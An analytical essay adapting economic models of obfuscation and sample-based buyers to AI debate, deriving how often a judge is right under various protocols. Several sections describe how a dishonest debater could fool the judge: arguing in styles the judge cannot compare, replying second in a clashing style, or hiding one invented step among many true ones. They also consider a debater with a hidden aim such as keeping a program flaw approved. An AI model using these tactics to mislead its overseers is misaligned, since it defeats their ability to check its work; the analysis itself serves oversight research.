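| Market share | Probability of winning |

The judge picks the answer with the smaller error when able to compare the two arguments, and picks the default otherwise. Like the buyer, the judge never makes a wrong comparison, which is a generous assumption.

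Firms in the market can earn a margin, a gain from being worse than they appear, beyond the gain from winning customers. A high price loses a firm some customers but earns it more from each one it keeps. Debaters who care only about winning have no such margin, because a large hidden error makes them win less often and brings them no other benefit.

### Accuracy when one side must defend a false answer

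Many experiments assign each debater an answer to defend. The instructions to debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, forbid either side to concede or abandon its statement. The errors in each answer are therefore fixed, and the debaters can choose only how to argue. Because the true side wins whenever the judge can compare the arguments, it tries to force a comparison, while the false side tries to avoid one. The whole debate is then the hide-and-seek game that Piccione and Spiegler used as an aid to studying prices.

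Suppose the debaters choose their styles simultaneously and the judge tosses a coin when the comparison fails. The judge is right whenever a comparison succeeds and half the time otherwise. In equilibrium a comparison succeeds with probability v\*, so

accuracy = v\* + (1 − v\*)/2 = (1 + v\*)/2.

In the market, this is the smallest share a firm can expect when it draws the lowest price, because it also wins every comparison.

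Two styles of argument that the judge cannot compare, such as calculation and analogy, work like the two currencies in the market. Each side does best to choose between them at random, so v\* is 1/2 and accuracy is 75%. With four incomparable styles, v\* is 1/4 and accuracy is 62.5%. With ten, accuracy is 55%, and it approaches 50% as more styles are added, even though the judge understands every argument.

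These figures assume that the true side is unpredictable. If it always used a calculation, perhaps because that made its case most rigorous, the false side would always use an analogy and accuracy would fall to 50%. In this game, a dishonest opponent can exploit any fixed way of arguing, even a clear one that a developer might want honest debaters to adopt.

Judges usually have some prior view, and experiments show that it affects their verdicts. Let d be the probability that the default is right. Then

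accuracy = v\* + (1 − v\*)d.

| Incomparable styles | Default right 30% of the time | Coin flip | Default right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 62.5% | 85% |
| 10 | 37% | 55% | 82% |

The formula also means that debate corrects a share v\* of the mistakes the judge would make by default. Debate therefore helps most where the judge's prior view is worst, though the judge may still do worse than a coin flip. The default's accuracy doesn't affect how the debaters argue, because as long as the default is sometimes wrong, the false side gains from a failed comparison and the true side loses.

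### Better comparability cannot lower accuracy

In the market with simple and complex formats, merging two simple formats raised the average price. Training a judge to compare two styles of argument can't backfire in this way when the debaters' sides are assigned.

Suppose the judge becomes better at comparing some pairs of styles and no worse at comparing any others. If the true side keeps choosing its styles as before, the chance of a comparison is at least as high as it was, whichever style the false side uses. The true side can therefore still secure at least the old v\*. The new value of the game is the most that the true side can secure, so it cannot be lower than the old one. Accuracy rises with v\* whenever the default is fallible, so accuracy cannot fall either.

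Piccione and Spiegler point out that in markets too, greater comparability raises what the seeker can secure and so lowers max-min profit. The perverse effect appears only in equilibrium profits, and it depended on mid-priced firms hiding more often after the merger. In an assigned-sides debate, the true side never has a reason to hide, so the reform can't push it into hiding. When the same example is translated to debate, v\* is 1/2 before and after the merger, and accuracy with a coin-flip default stays at 75%.

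The argument does not cover a ban on a style, because a ban takes options away from both debaters. Suppose there is one plain style and four technical ones. The judge can compare the plain style with any technical one half the time but can't compare different technical styles. If the true side always uses the plain style and the false side always uses a technical one, accuracy is 75%. Banning the technical styles raises accuracy to 100%, but banning the plain style lowers it to 62.5%. So banning a style can lower accuracy if the true side relies on it.

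### Where a margin could come from

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* shows that this choice can be treated as a symmetric zero-sum game in which each debater anticipates how the argument between any two answers would go. Suppose the judge flips a coin whenever it cannot compare the arguments. A debater that gives the true answer then wins at least half the time, whatever its opponent does. It wins half the time against another true answer. Against a false answer, it wins whenever the judge can compare the arguments and half the time otherwise. A debater that gives a false answer wins less than half the time against an honest opponent who tries to make the arguments comparable.

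Both debaters therefore tell the truth in every equilibrium, even with ten incomparable styles. The judge who is right 55% of the time when sides are assigned is always right when debaters choose their answers. An assigned-sides experiment measures how well a judge catches a debater that has to defend a falsehood. A debater that can choose its answer and is rewarded only for winning gains nothing extra from a falsehood, so it has no reason to accept the handicap of defending one.

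A biased default can give a debater a reason to give the false answer, because that answer may then be more likely to win. Suppose the judge's prior view on a question is right with probability d, and both debaters know this. A true answer beats a false one with probability v\* + (1 − v\*)d, which is also the judge's accuracy when sides are assigned. If the debaters can choose their answers, both give the true one when this probability is above one half and the false one when it is below. With d = 0.3 and two incomparable styles, the probability is 65%, so both tell the truth and the judge is always right. With ten styles it is 37%, so both lie and the judge is always wrong.

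To bring back the market's perverse effect, debaters need to gain from the error itself. Let e be the hidden error, from 0 for the true answer to 1 for the worst answer the judge would ever accept. Suppose a debater that wins earns 1 plus a bonus of ke, and that the default is again a coin flip. If both tell the truth, each earns 1/2 on average. A debater that switches to the worst answer and hides earns (1 + k)(1 − v\*)/2 against an honest opponent who chooses styles as a seeker would. Telling the truth remains an equilibrium only if

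k ≤ v\*/(1 − v\*).

With two incomparable styles, lying is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds the value of a win. With four styles the threshold is a third of a win, and with ten it is a ninth. When debaters are free to tell the truth and the default is unbiased, incomparable styles do no damage by themselves, but they reduce the bonus needed to make lying worthwhile.

With a large enough bonus, the debate becomes Piccione and Spiegler's market. At k = 2, a win is worth between 1 and 3, rising with the error, just as a sale is worth more at a higher price. Both debaters can gain at the judge's expense, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The equilibria of the two markets in the merger example carry over to the debate because no firm in either market charges less than a third of the highest price. In these equilibria, merging the two simple styles raises the average error of the winning answer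 from 0.44 to 0.5.

A margin worth two wins is very large, and one possible source, though not an obvious one, is effort. Suppose finding and defending the true answer takes effort equivalent to losing c wins, while a false answer takes none. Honesty then survives only if c is at most v\*/2, which is a quarter of a win with two incomparable styles and a twentieth with ten. A developer could create this disadvantage unintentionally, for example by penalising long outputs or heavy use of computing time. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time, which is some reassurance that honesty need not be prohibitively difficult. But that payoff is the probability of getting the desired verdict, with no deduction for effort, so the result does not rule out a margin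 of this kind.

The other possible source of a margin is an aim besides winning. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can pursue such an aim while the verdict stays correct. The aim would create a margin only if a wrong verdict served it better than a right one. For example, a system that aimed to keep a particular flaw in a program would gain something beyond the reward for winning if the judge approved the flawed version. Training on verdicts alone gives a debater no such aim, but a system might have one from earlier training. Whether the margin matters depends on how large it is compared with the reward for winning, and on how many ways of arguing the judge cannot compare.

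### Who speaks second

So far the debaters have chosen their styles simultaneously. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, note that most experiments use simultaneous turns, in which each debater sees only the previous rounds. If the debaters speak in sequence, the second has an extra chance to attack and gets the last word. The second speaker also sees which style the first has chosen, which can decide the debate when sides are assigned.

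If the false side speaks first, the true side can reply in the same style, and the judge then compares the arguments and decides correctly. If the true side speaks first, the false side can reply in whichever style is hardest to compare with the true side's. When the styles are incomparable, the comparison always fails, and accuracy falls to d, its level without a debate. Choosing a style at random doesn't help the true side, because the false side sees the choice before replying.

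A designer who draws the speaking order at random therefore gets 75% accuracy with a coin-flip default and any number of incomparable styles. With ten styles, this is much better than the 55% from simultaneous turns. But simultaneous turns are sometimes better. If there are four styles and the judge can compare each with all but one of the others, simultaneous turns give 87.5%, because the false side rarely picks the style that blocks comparison by chance. A random order still gives only 75%, because a false second speaker always finds that style. Speaking first hurts the true side least when it has a style that is fairly easy to compare with all the others. With the plain style and four technical ones, the true side does as well speaking first as with simultaneous turns.

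Longer debates should help the true side considerably. If the judge can compare an argument with anything the opponent said earlier, the true side needs only one later turn to answer in the style the false side has already used. The false side cannot protect itself by changing style again, because its earlier argument is still on the record.

That conclusion depends on the true side being able to make its case in any style, just as the market's firms can combine any format with any price. The true side may not be able to do this. There may be no other town similar enough to the one with the reservoir to support a sound analogy, and a mathematical proof may have no convincing counterpart in statistics. A false side that speaks first would then benefit from choosing a style in which the truth is hard to argue.

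A judge could also rule against a second speaker who prevents a comparison by replying in a different style. The true side then wins whether it speaks first or second, provided both sides can argue in any style. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a related kind of rule. In their model, five facts each support one of two outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that most of the facts support. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but the listener has time to hear only two. Across the 32 possible combinations of facts, the best rules produce the equivalent of five mistakes in simultaneous debate, four with one speaker and three in sequential debate. The best sequential rules accept only certain replies to each opening argument. For instance, if the first speaker cites fact 1, the second can win only by citing fact 2, even though facts 3, 4 and 5 carry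 just as much information. If the second speaker doesn't cite fact 2, the listener learns that it supports the first speaker's side.

People seem to have a similar intuition about which replies count. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to rebut an opponent's evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by citing one city where it had improved. The options were Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although the distance between cities was irrelevant. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of a second group of 62 chose Brussels. The students were choosing replies, not judging a debate, so this is only indirect evidence that judges would reward a reply in kind, but it suggests that judges would find the rule natural.

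Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it helps to speak first or second. Carro and colleagues had four AI models debate 145 subjective questions before a weaker AI judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy, and the advantage may have come from having the last word. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The style model predicts the opposite. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* notes that anchoring and framing might favour the first speaker in realistic debates.

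The human result is weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same within each. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may have been harder. Neither experiment had debaters who learned through training to choose styles that help or prevent comparison. A direct test would have to train debaters to do this, then run each question in both speaking orders.

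### Whether arguments in the same style are comparable

Replying in kind relies on the judge always being able to compare two arguments in the same style. Piccione and Spiegler make the same assumption about price formats for simplicity, and say that their results need only minor changes if two prices in the same format can be compared only some of the time. If the judge can compare two arguments in the same style with probability s, and can never compare arguments in different styles, v\* falls from 1/m to s/m. With two styles, s = 0.6 and a judge who flips a coin when it can't compare the arguments, accuracy is 65% instead of 75%. Even a true side that speaks second and copies its opponent's style wins only 80% of the time.

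Some styles may also be easier to compare than others. Suppose the judge can always compare two analogies, can compare two formal derivations only a quarter of the time, and can never compare a derivation with an analogy. The false side then favours derivations to avoid comparison, and the true side favours them too because the judge can compare only arguments of the same style. In equilibrium, each side uses derivations four times out of five. If the judge flips a coin whenever it can't compare the arguments, its accuracy is 60%.

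On some questions, a careful judge can be misled even when both debaters use exactly the same kind of argument. In one example in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, debaters can only reveal facts, which are always true, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Suppose the question is whether a plan meets ten independent conditions, each as likely to hold as not, and all ten hold. With six turns, the honest debater can establish six of them, and the other debater only has to reveal facts about something else. Four conditions remain open, so the judge puts the probability that the plan meets all ten at one in sixteen and sides with the false answer. The true answer takes more facts to establish than the debate allows, so the judge gets it wrong even though neither debater has used an unfamiliar style or said anything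 untrue.

In the detective-story experiment, both sides drew on the same evidence and followed the same sequence of speeches. Liu and colleagues altered one side's rhetoric in most of the debates, but this moved verdicts by less than nine percentage points. If arguments in broadly the same style were always comparable, the judges should therefore have been right in the great majority of debates, whichever side spoke first. With both speaking orders combined, they were right only about half the time.

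A low figure could mean that the judges could rarely compare the arguments, or that their defaults were poor. With a coin-flip default, accuracy of one half implies that comparisons almost never succeeded. But if the judges' first impressions were right only 30% of the time, they would reach the same accuracy by comparing successfully about 29% of the time. Poor first impressions are plausible here because, for each story, the researchers used the innocent person readers had suspected most as the false suspect.

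Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who wrote explanations. The first group may simply have read more carefully. But if attention to physical evidence made the difference, a judge's chance of comparing the arguments successfully depends on which parts the judge examines, even when both sides argue in the same style.

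## Choosing by a small sample

A buyer who can compare any two prices may still look at only a few of them. Banks charge separately for overdrafts, transfers, lost cards and dozens of other services, and few people read the whole list before opening an account. Someone might look up the overdraft fee at three banks, choose the bank with the lowest, and then pay its charges for everything else. Spiegler modeled how firms respond to such buyers in a 2005 draft and the 2006 paper on boundedly rational expectations. In his model, more competition leads firms to spread their good and bad terms further apart without changing the average.

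### One dimension from each firm

Each of n firms offers a service with a very large number of dimensions, such as a bank's individual services or the contingencies that a life insurance policy covers. Each dimension creates a surplus of 1, of which the firm gives the buyer a share x and keeps the rest. At x = 1 the buyer gets the service at cost, and at x = 0 the buyer pays its full value. A firm's strategy is a distribution G, where G(x) is the fraction of dimensions in which the buyer gets x or less.

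The buyer looks at one random dimension of each firm, goes to the firm with the best terms there, and breaks ties at random. From then on the buyer gets that firm's terms in every dimension, so what matters to both sides is the firm's average, μ. The firm's profit is

(1 − μ) · P,

where P is the probability that the buyer picks it. The terms the buyer happened to see affect P, but have no further influence on what the buyer pays.

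This way of choosing is called S(1), for one sample of each option. It comes from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998), which models people who know their options but not how the consequences come about. For example, a newcomer to a town tries each route to work once and keeps the one that did best, though a baseball game may have blocked the truly best route on the day of the trial. In the paper's games, every player chooses this way. An equilibrium is a stable pattern of behaviour in which the share of people using each action equals the chance that it comes out best in a newcomer's sample.

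Such patterns can include actions that are never sensible. In one of their examples, two people own two books each, and each values one of the other's books three times as much as one of their own. Each decides how many to give away, with no promise of anything in return. Keeping both books is better whatever the other person does. Yet there is an equilibrium in which 48% of people give away at least one, because some newcomers tried giving when their partner was generous and keeping when their partner was not.

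In Spiegler's market, only the buyers use S(1). The firms are fully rational and know how buyers choose, so the ordinary Nash equilibrium applies to them. Spiegler connects the buyers' mistake to what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called belief in the law of small numbers, the tendency to expect a small sample to resemble the population it comes from. S(1) is an extreme case because the sample is a single observation.

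### What firms offer

If each firm had to offer the same terms in every dimension, one look would be enough for the buyer to always choose correctly. Firms would then undercut each other, as in the lamp market, and buyers would get the whole surplus.

A firm can do better by varying its terms across dimensions. Suppose two of three firms spread their terms evenly between 0 and 1. If the third offers x = 1/2 on every dimension, it beats both rivals a quarter of the time and keeps half the surplus, for a profit of 0.125. If it instead makes half its dimensions perfect and half worthless, its average is still 1/2, but it wins whenever the buyer looks at a perfect dimension. This happens half the time, so its profit doubles to 0.25.

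In the draft, where x must lie between 0 and 1, Spiegler proves that the market has exactly one symmetric equilibrium. With two firms, terms are spread evenly over the whole range. With more than two, a fraction 1 − A of each firm's dimensions is perfect, where A is the solution between 1/2 and 1 of

Aⁿ − 2A + 1 = 0.

Values in the remaining dimensions follow G(x) = (2x/n)^(1/(n−1)), up to a maximum of (n/2)Aⁿ⁻¹. With three firms, about 38% of dimensions are perfect and the others are each worth at most 0.57 to the buyer. As n grows, each firm's service approaches half perfect dimensions and half worthless ones, the most varied distribution possible.

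The assumption that no dimension can be better than perfect rules out prices below cost. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes the published version, which drops this assumption and allows any price up to the buyer's valuation of 1, including negative prices. Spiegler (2012), in *Consumer bounded rationality and rigidity/flexibility retail price patterns*, gives a formula that also covers this version. The same G(x) then applies without a break up to a best value of n/2, and the group of exactly perfect dimensions disappears.

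| Firms | Draft: perfect dimensions | Draft: best of the others | Below-cost prices allowed: dimensions sold at a loss | Below-cost prices allowed: best terms | Buyer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1 | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.57 | 18% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 46% | 0.32 | 21% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 49% | 0.10 | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.01 | 16% | 5 | 0.5 |

When ten firms can price below cost, roughly 65% of dimensions give the buyer less than a tenth of the surplus, while on a few the firm loses up to 4 each. The half-perfect, half-worthless pattern therefore depends on the cap. The capped version resembles an argument, because a step in an argument can be no better than sound. In both versions, as the last column shows, buyers get half the surplus on average and the firms together get the other half, however many firms there are.

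### Why competition adds variance and not value

The average stays at 1/2 because a firm's chance of winning is linear in the terms the buyer sees, over the range of terms that firms use. H(x) is the probability that a firm wins the buyer when the inspected dimension offers x. Suppose a firm uses terms of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and H(0.4) is less than halfway between H(0.2) and H(0.6). The firm could then take some dimensions at 0.4, worsen half of them to 0.2 and improve the other half to 0.6. Its average would not change, but it would win more buyers. If H(0.4) were more than halfway, the firm would win more buyers by moving dimensions from both ends to the middle. Neither change can win more buyers in equilibrium, so H must be a straight line over the terms that firms use. Spiegler adapted this argument from a 1993 election model by Roger Myerson, in which candidates divide a fixed budget among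 voters.

The line also passes through zero. If all firms offered x = 0 in a noticeable share of their dimensions, any one of them could improve those terms by a hair and win all the ties, at almost no cost. No firm leaves a cluster there, and a buyer who sees x = 0 at one firm therefore sees something better at another. So H(x) = kx for some number k, the firm wins with probability kμ on average, and its profit is

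(1 − μ) · kμ.

This is largest at μ = 1/2, whatever k is. More rivals make k smaller, because each firm wins fewer buyers at any given terms, but a smaller k doesn't change how generous a firm should be. In a symmetric equilibrium each firm wins 1/n of the buyers, so k = 2/n.

More rivals change which dimensions are worth having. If all rivals spread their terms evenly between 0 and 1, a dimension at x = 1/2 beats one rival half the time but beats nine rivals at once only one time in 512, while a perfect dimension still wins. Each dimension of a bank's service can attract customers and bring in revenue from existing ones, but when there are many banks, a middling fee attracts almost no one. So the bank does better to charge little for some services, as bait, and as much as possible for the rest. Economists call the bait a loss leader when its price is below cost. In this market, more loss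 leaders are a sign of more obfuscation, though a shopper might take them as a sign of fiercer competition.

Firms also randomise for a different reason than in Piccione and Spiegler's market, where a firm varied its formats partly so that its rival could not predict them. Here firms vary their fees to mislead buyers, so a rival could know a firm's whole fee list without harming that firm.

How badly buyers fare depends on the worst terms a firm can impose. If x can fall as low as a, where a is below zero, the same calculation gives an average of (1 + a)/2. (The draft has ½ − a, which must be a slip, since buyers would then do better as the worst possible terms got worse.) With a floor of −1, a bad dimension can harm buyers as much as a perfect one benefits them, and they gain nothing on average. With no floor there is no equilibrium, because a firm could win some buyers with a few very good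 dimensions and take an unlimited amount from them in the others.

Spiegler could not rule out asymmetric equilibria with more than two firms. If any exist, at least n − 1 firms still offer 1/2 on average and none offers more, so buyers do no better in them.

A companion paper by Spiegler, *The Market for Quacks*, shows that sampling alone does not defeat competition. Its sellers are healers whose treatments work no better than doing nothing. Patients rely on a single anecdote about each healer, and the healers compete on price. Patients lose by relying on anecdotes, but the loss disappears as the number of healers grows. The healers can't change how varied their results are, so they can attract more patients only by charging less. In the market for complex services, firms control the variation and can use it to attract buyers.

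### Which dimensions the buyer sees

The model assumes that the buyer's sample is independent of what the buyer later uses. Spiegler calls this a great simplification, and the result depends on it. If buyers know that they will need exactly one service and sample only that one, they receive the terms they saw, and the market reverts to Bertrand competition. If firms can choose which dimension buyers see, for example through advertising, they can show one perfect dimension and charge the full value for almost everything else.

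Buyers often agree on what to check first, such as the interest rate on the main account. Firms then offer the best possible terms in that dimension. If buyers ignore every other dimension, firms offer nothing in the rest. If buyers also sample one of the other dimensions at random, the equilibrium above applies to all of those others. A headline figure that everyone checks therefore protects buyers only in the dimension it describes, which may be a small part of the service.

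Buyers could also learn from experience. Spiegler accepts that they may eventually know every bank's charges, but expects them to rely on partial knowledge for a long time. This seems right for accounts that people open once a decade, but less so for groceries they buy every week. The model can also describe choices based on anecdotes, such as picking a plumber because a friend had one good visit. The distribution G then describes how the plumber's treatment of customers varies.

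### When firms choose quality as well

So far the surplus is fixed, and firms only take a share of it. In an extension, Spiegler lets a firm choose how much to spend on each dimension. Spending c produces quality f(c), with diminishing returns, so the surplus f(c) − c reaches its maximum s\* at a single efficient level of spending, c\*. Prices cannot be negative. The buyer again looks at one dimension per firm, but now compares quality minus price.

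The firms' combined profit is s\*/2, regardless of their number, n. But once n exceeds 2(c\*/s\* + 1), they spend more than the efficient amount on some dimensions. A firm that wants to attract buyers with something better than a free, efficient service cannot cut the price further, so it has to raise quality, even where the extra quality costs more than it is worth to the buyer.

For example, suppose that f(c) = 2√c. The efficient dimension costs 1 to produce and is worth 2, for a surplus of 1. With up to four firms, no surplus is lost, and buyers get 0.5. With ten firms, the most expensive dimension costs 4 and is worth 4, so it creates no surplus, and buyers get 0.47 on average. With fifty, the most expensive dimension costs 24 and is worth less than 10. The buyers' average falls to 0.30, and it approaches zero as the number of firms grows. The firms' profit stays at 0.5 throughout, so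 buyers bear the entire loss.

The abstract of the published version also concludes that competition causes waste and that Spiegler's consumers bear the loss. But the loss is large only when many firms compete. In this example, it is only 3% of the surplus with ten firms.

### Giving up a better alternative

A buyer who must choose one of the firms cannot avoid a bad bargain. To examine whether the market harms buyers, Spiegler gives them an alternative outside it, such as keeping their money in a familiar savings scheme. The buyer knows the alternative's exact value, μ₀, which is greater than 1/2.

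Full knowledge of a better option ought to help. It would help a rational buyer, who would never accept an average of 1/2 instead. But with three or more firms, each firm responds by making half its dimensions perfect and half worthless. Terms below μ₀ no longer attract anyone, so a firm that offers them may as well offer nothing there. It uses the revenue to pay for perfect terms elsewhere. (With two firms this happens only if the alternative is better still.)

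The buyer keeps the alternative only if every inspected dimension turns out to be worthless. The chance of leaving it is therefore

1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

which is 87.5% with three firms and 99.9% with ten. Each buyer who leaves loses μ₀ − 1/2. If the alternative is worth 0.8, buyers facing three firms lose 0.26 on average compared with having no access to the market at all, and buyers facing ten lose almost 0.3. Spiegler calls this market exploitation. Adding firms makes it worse, because each one is another chance for the buyer to see something perfect.

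The figure of 87.5% again depends on the cap on x. The 2006 paper treats below-cost prices and outside options separately, and Spiegler combined them in 2012. In the 2012 version, firms charge the full price of 1 in some dimensions and a range of "sale" prices in the others, all below the price of the alternative. If the alternative costs 0.2, which again leaves the buyer 0.8, three firms charge full price in 63% of dimensions and between −1 and 0.2 in the rest. Buyers choose a firm over the alternative 75% of the time, or 89% with ten firms. They still pay 0.5 on average, although they could have bought the same thing for 0.2.

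Spiegler suggests that this could explain why supermarket products often have a stable regular price with occasional discounts of varying size. The match is suggestive, but other theories fit the same pattern. In one, a monopolist's customers dislike losses, and in another, sellers find it costly to gather information. A more distinctive prediction of the sampling model is that discounts become rarer and deeper when there are more competitors or the outside option improves.

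### Larger samples

Osborne and Rubinstein also define S(K), in which a person samples each option K times. In the market, the buyer looks at K dimensions of each firm and picks the firm with the best average. A larger K brings the buyer closer to knowing the true averages.

Spiegler does not solve this version, but he finds a floor under the firms' profits. A firm can always make K/(K + 1) of its dimensions perfect and the rest worthless. With probability (K/(K + 1))^K, everything the buyer inspects there is perfect. No rival can then look better, and at worst all n firms tie and this one wins with probability 1/n. It keeps 1/(K + 1) of the surplus from each buyer. Since every firm can do this, the firms together must earn at least

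K^K/(K + 1)^(K+1).

Spiegler solves one special case exactly, in which buyers have an outside option they know to be perfect. A firm can then attract a buyer only if all its sampled dimensions are perfect, and every firm uses the strategy just described. As the number of firms grows, their combined profit approaches 1/(K + 1).

| Dimensions sampled per firm | Floor on total profit | Total profit with a perfect outside option and very many firms |
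|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.091 |

The floor can be well below firms' actual profit. At K = 1 without an outside option, that profit is 0.5, twice the floor. Even so, the floor falls slowly, dropping below 1% only when a buyer inspects at least 37 dimensions of every firm. In the special case, a buyer who inspects ten dimensions of each firm still gives up a perfect option for a worthless one about a tenth of the time.

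The exact solution is hard to find when the buyer makes several observations, because the buyer then sees their average, which the firm doesn't directly control. A firm that offers both perfect and worthless dimensions can't prevent the buyer from sometimes seeing an average in between. With only one observation, the firm can stop offering any level of terms it finds unprofitable.

Firms with more customers might also generate more anecdotes, which would give buyers larger samples. Spiegler points out that a firm could then want fewer customers, since being well known makes it harder to mislead buyers. It might even make its terms worse to stay obscure.

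### Could the buyer be rational but uninformed?

Economists often object to models like this one that a standard model with rational people would produce the same behaviour. Spiegler's buyers may just lack information rather than be naive. A single buyer's behaviour is easy to justify in this way. A buyer who believes that each firm offers the same terms in all its dimensions, and that only the firms differ, reasons correctly in choosing by one observation, although that belief is false in this market.

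A stronger form of the objection replaces the buyers with people who see only one dimension per firm, but who know how firms behave in equilibrium and draw the right conclusions from what they see. One equilibrium of this game looks exactly like Spiegler's. In it, all firms offer the same distribution with the same average, so a rational buyer is indifferent between them and may as well pick the one with the best-looking dimension.

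Spiegler replies that the new game has many other equilibria, including one in which every firm offers nothing in any dimension. Reproducing the original result also requires buyers to hold odd beliefs. With three firms, for example, buyers in equilibrium never see terms between 0.57 and 1. If one firm switched to offering 0.6 in every dimension, a buyer who saw 0.6 and guessed the reason would choose that firm over the others, which average 0.5. The firm would win every buyer and earn 0.4 instead of 1/6. To prevent this, the rational buyers must refuse to believe that the firm has become better in every dimension, although nothing in the game gives them a reason to doubt it.

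The objection fails completely once there is a known alternative worth more than 1/2. Rational buyers may not know the terms in any particular dimension, but they cannot be wrong on average about what firms offer, so they would never keep leaving an alternative worth 0.8 for firms that average 0.5. This suggests testing whether buyers are naive or merely uninformed by offering them a safe option of known value and seeing whether one attractive detail elsewhere draws them away.

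Spiegler (2011) returned to the question in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, using this same market as a test case. He argues that rational versions of such models tend to bring "unwarranted 'extra baggage'", and concludes that economists who dismiss a model of bounded rationality because a rational one can imitate it should face a greater burden of proof. Rubinstein proposes judging these models instead by whether the procedure they give people makes sense and resembles something seen in real life.

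The objection is partly right about the basic model. All the firms in its equilibrium are equally good, so a buyer who uses S(1) does no worse than one who reads every fee list. The harm comes from what firms offer when they expect buyers in general to sample, and one careful buyer does not change those offers. Spiegler adds that even a rational model that predicted the same behaviour would not settle how well buyers are doing. Naive buyers would regret their choice on learning the full terms, and a model that assumes they already understood the market leaves out that regret.

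## A judge who can check only a few steps

Few people read all of a long argument, just as few read all of a bank's fee list. A judge with limited time may check a few steps and assume the rest are like them, much as Spiegler's buyers judged a bank by one fee. The calculations that follow are new and adapt his sampling procedure to debate.

### Where to put the weak steps

In the reservoir debate, the true side calculates that the water would run out in month 19 of a 24-month drought. The opposing debater, who must show that the water would last, has to add roughly five months of water to its own calculation. It can overstate the inflow a little in every month, or get 23 months right and invent a large spring that feeds the reservoir in the remaining month. A judge who closely checks one random month from each calculation would always catch the small exaggerations, but would find the invented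 spring only one time in 24. The rest of the time the judge would have to guess at random, and so would be right 52% of the time overall.

More generally, suppose each step has a quality between 0 and 1 that the judge sees on inspecting it. The judge inspects one random step from each argument and sides with the debater whose step is better. The evidence fixes the average quality of each side's steps, a for the true side and b for the false side, with a at least as large as b. The debaters choose only how to distribute that quality across their steps. Firms in Spiegler's market also chose their average, because worse terms earned them more from each customer, but a debater who cares only about winning has no reason to lower its average.

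In *Allocation Games with Caps*, Hart (2016) calls this kind of contest a Lotto game. Each of two players chooses a distribution of nonnegative numbers with a given average, and each wants to draw the higher number. Hart (2008) solved a version with whole numbers in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*. Myerson's election model, from which Spiegler adapted his proof, describes a similar contest.

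Suppose first that a is at most 1/2, and that the true side spreads its quality evenly between 0 and 2a. A false step of quality y then beats a random true step with probability at most y/(2a). The false side therefore wins with probability at most b/(2a), however it arranges its steps. It can also secure that much, by copying the true side's even spread in a share b/a of its steps and abandoning the rest. It wins half the time when the judge inspects a copied step. So

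accuracy = 1 − b/(2a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the judge is right 70% of the time. The false side abandons 40% of its steps and uses the saved quality to make the other 60% look exactly like the true side's. If both debaters spread their quality evenly across their steps, the judge would compare 0.5 with 0.3 and always be right.

The true side would be making a mistake if it alone kept its quality even across steps. If all its steps had quality 0.5, a false side that knew the judge would look at only one step could raise 60% of its own steps to just above 0.5, abandon the rest and win almost 60% of the time.

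When a is above 1/2, the true side can't spread its steps up to 2a, because no step can be better than perfect. Instead, it makes a share (2a − 1)/a of them perfect and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 2(1 − a). The false side again copies this pattern as far as its average allows, and the formula for accuracy stays the same. With averages of 0.8 and 0.5, the judge is right about 69% of the time.

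The formula also covers a judge who looks at the same issue in both arguments and cares more about some issues than others. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations*, show that when two players divide budgets among several contests, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the budgets, because both players put more into the contests that matter more. They then restrict one player to a single contest at a time. Suppose the judge picks one of three issues, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the weaker debater has half the stronger one's budget. The stronger debater wins 75% of the time if both can prepare every issue, and about 80% if the weaker one can prepare only one. Their model sets no upper limit on quality, so these figures are better suited to how well debaters prepare than to how sound their arguments are.

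As with incomparable styles, the judge is less accurate only when one side has to defend a falsehood, or when the falsehood is easier to argue.

### One failed step

Many arguments are chains in which every step has to hold. A judge of such an argument might use a veto rule, under which any step that fails inspection sinks the argument. Suppose the judge checks K random steps on each side. The true argument is flawless, and a share ε of the steps in the false one fail. The false argument survives with probability (1 − ε)^K, and the judge then tosses a coin, so

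accuracy = 1 − (1 − ε)^K/2.

| Share of false side's steps that fail | 1 check | 10 checks | 100 checks | Checks needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 83% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 55% | 82% | 161 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 50.5% | 55% | 1,609 |

Ten checks are useful when one step in ten is flawed, but when one step in a hundred is flawed, they are no more likely to find an error than a single check is at one in ten. The false side will therefore try to confine its error to one step and add as many true but unnecessary steps as it can, which makes the error less likely to be caught.

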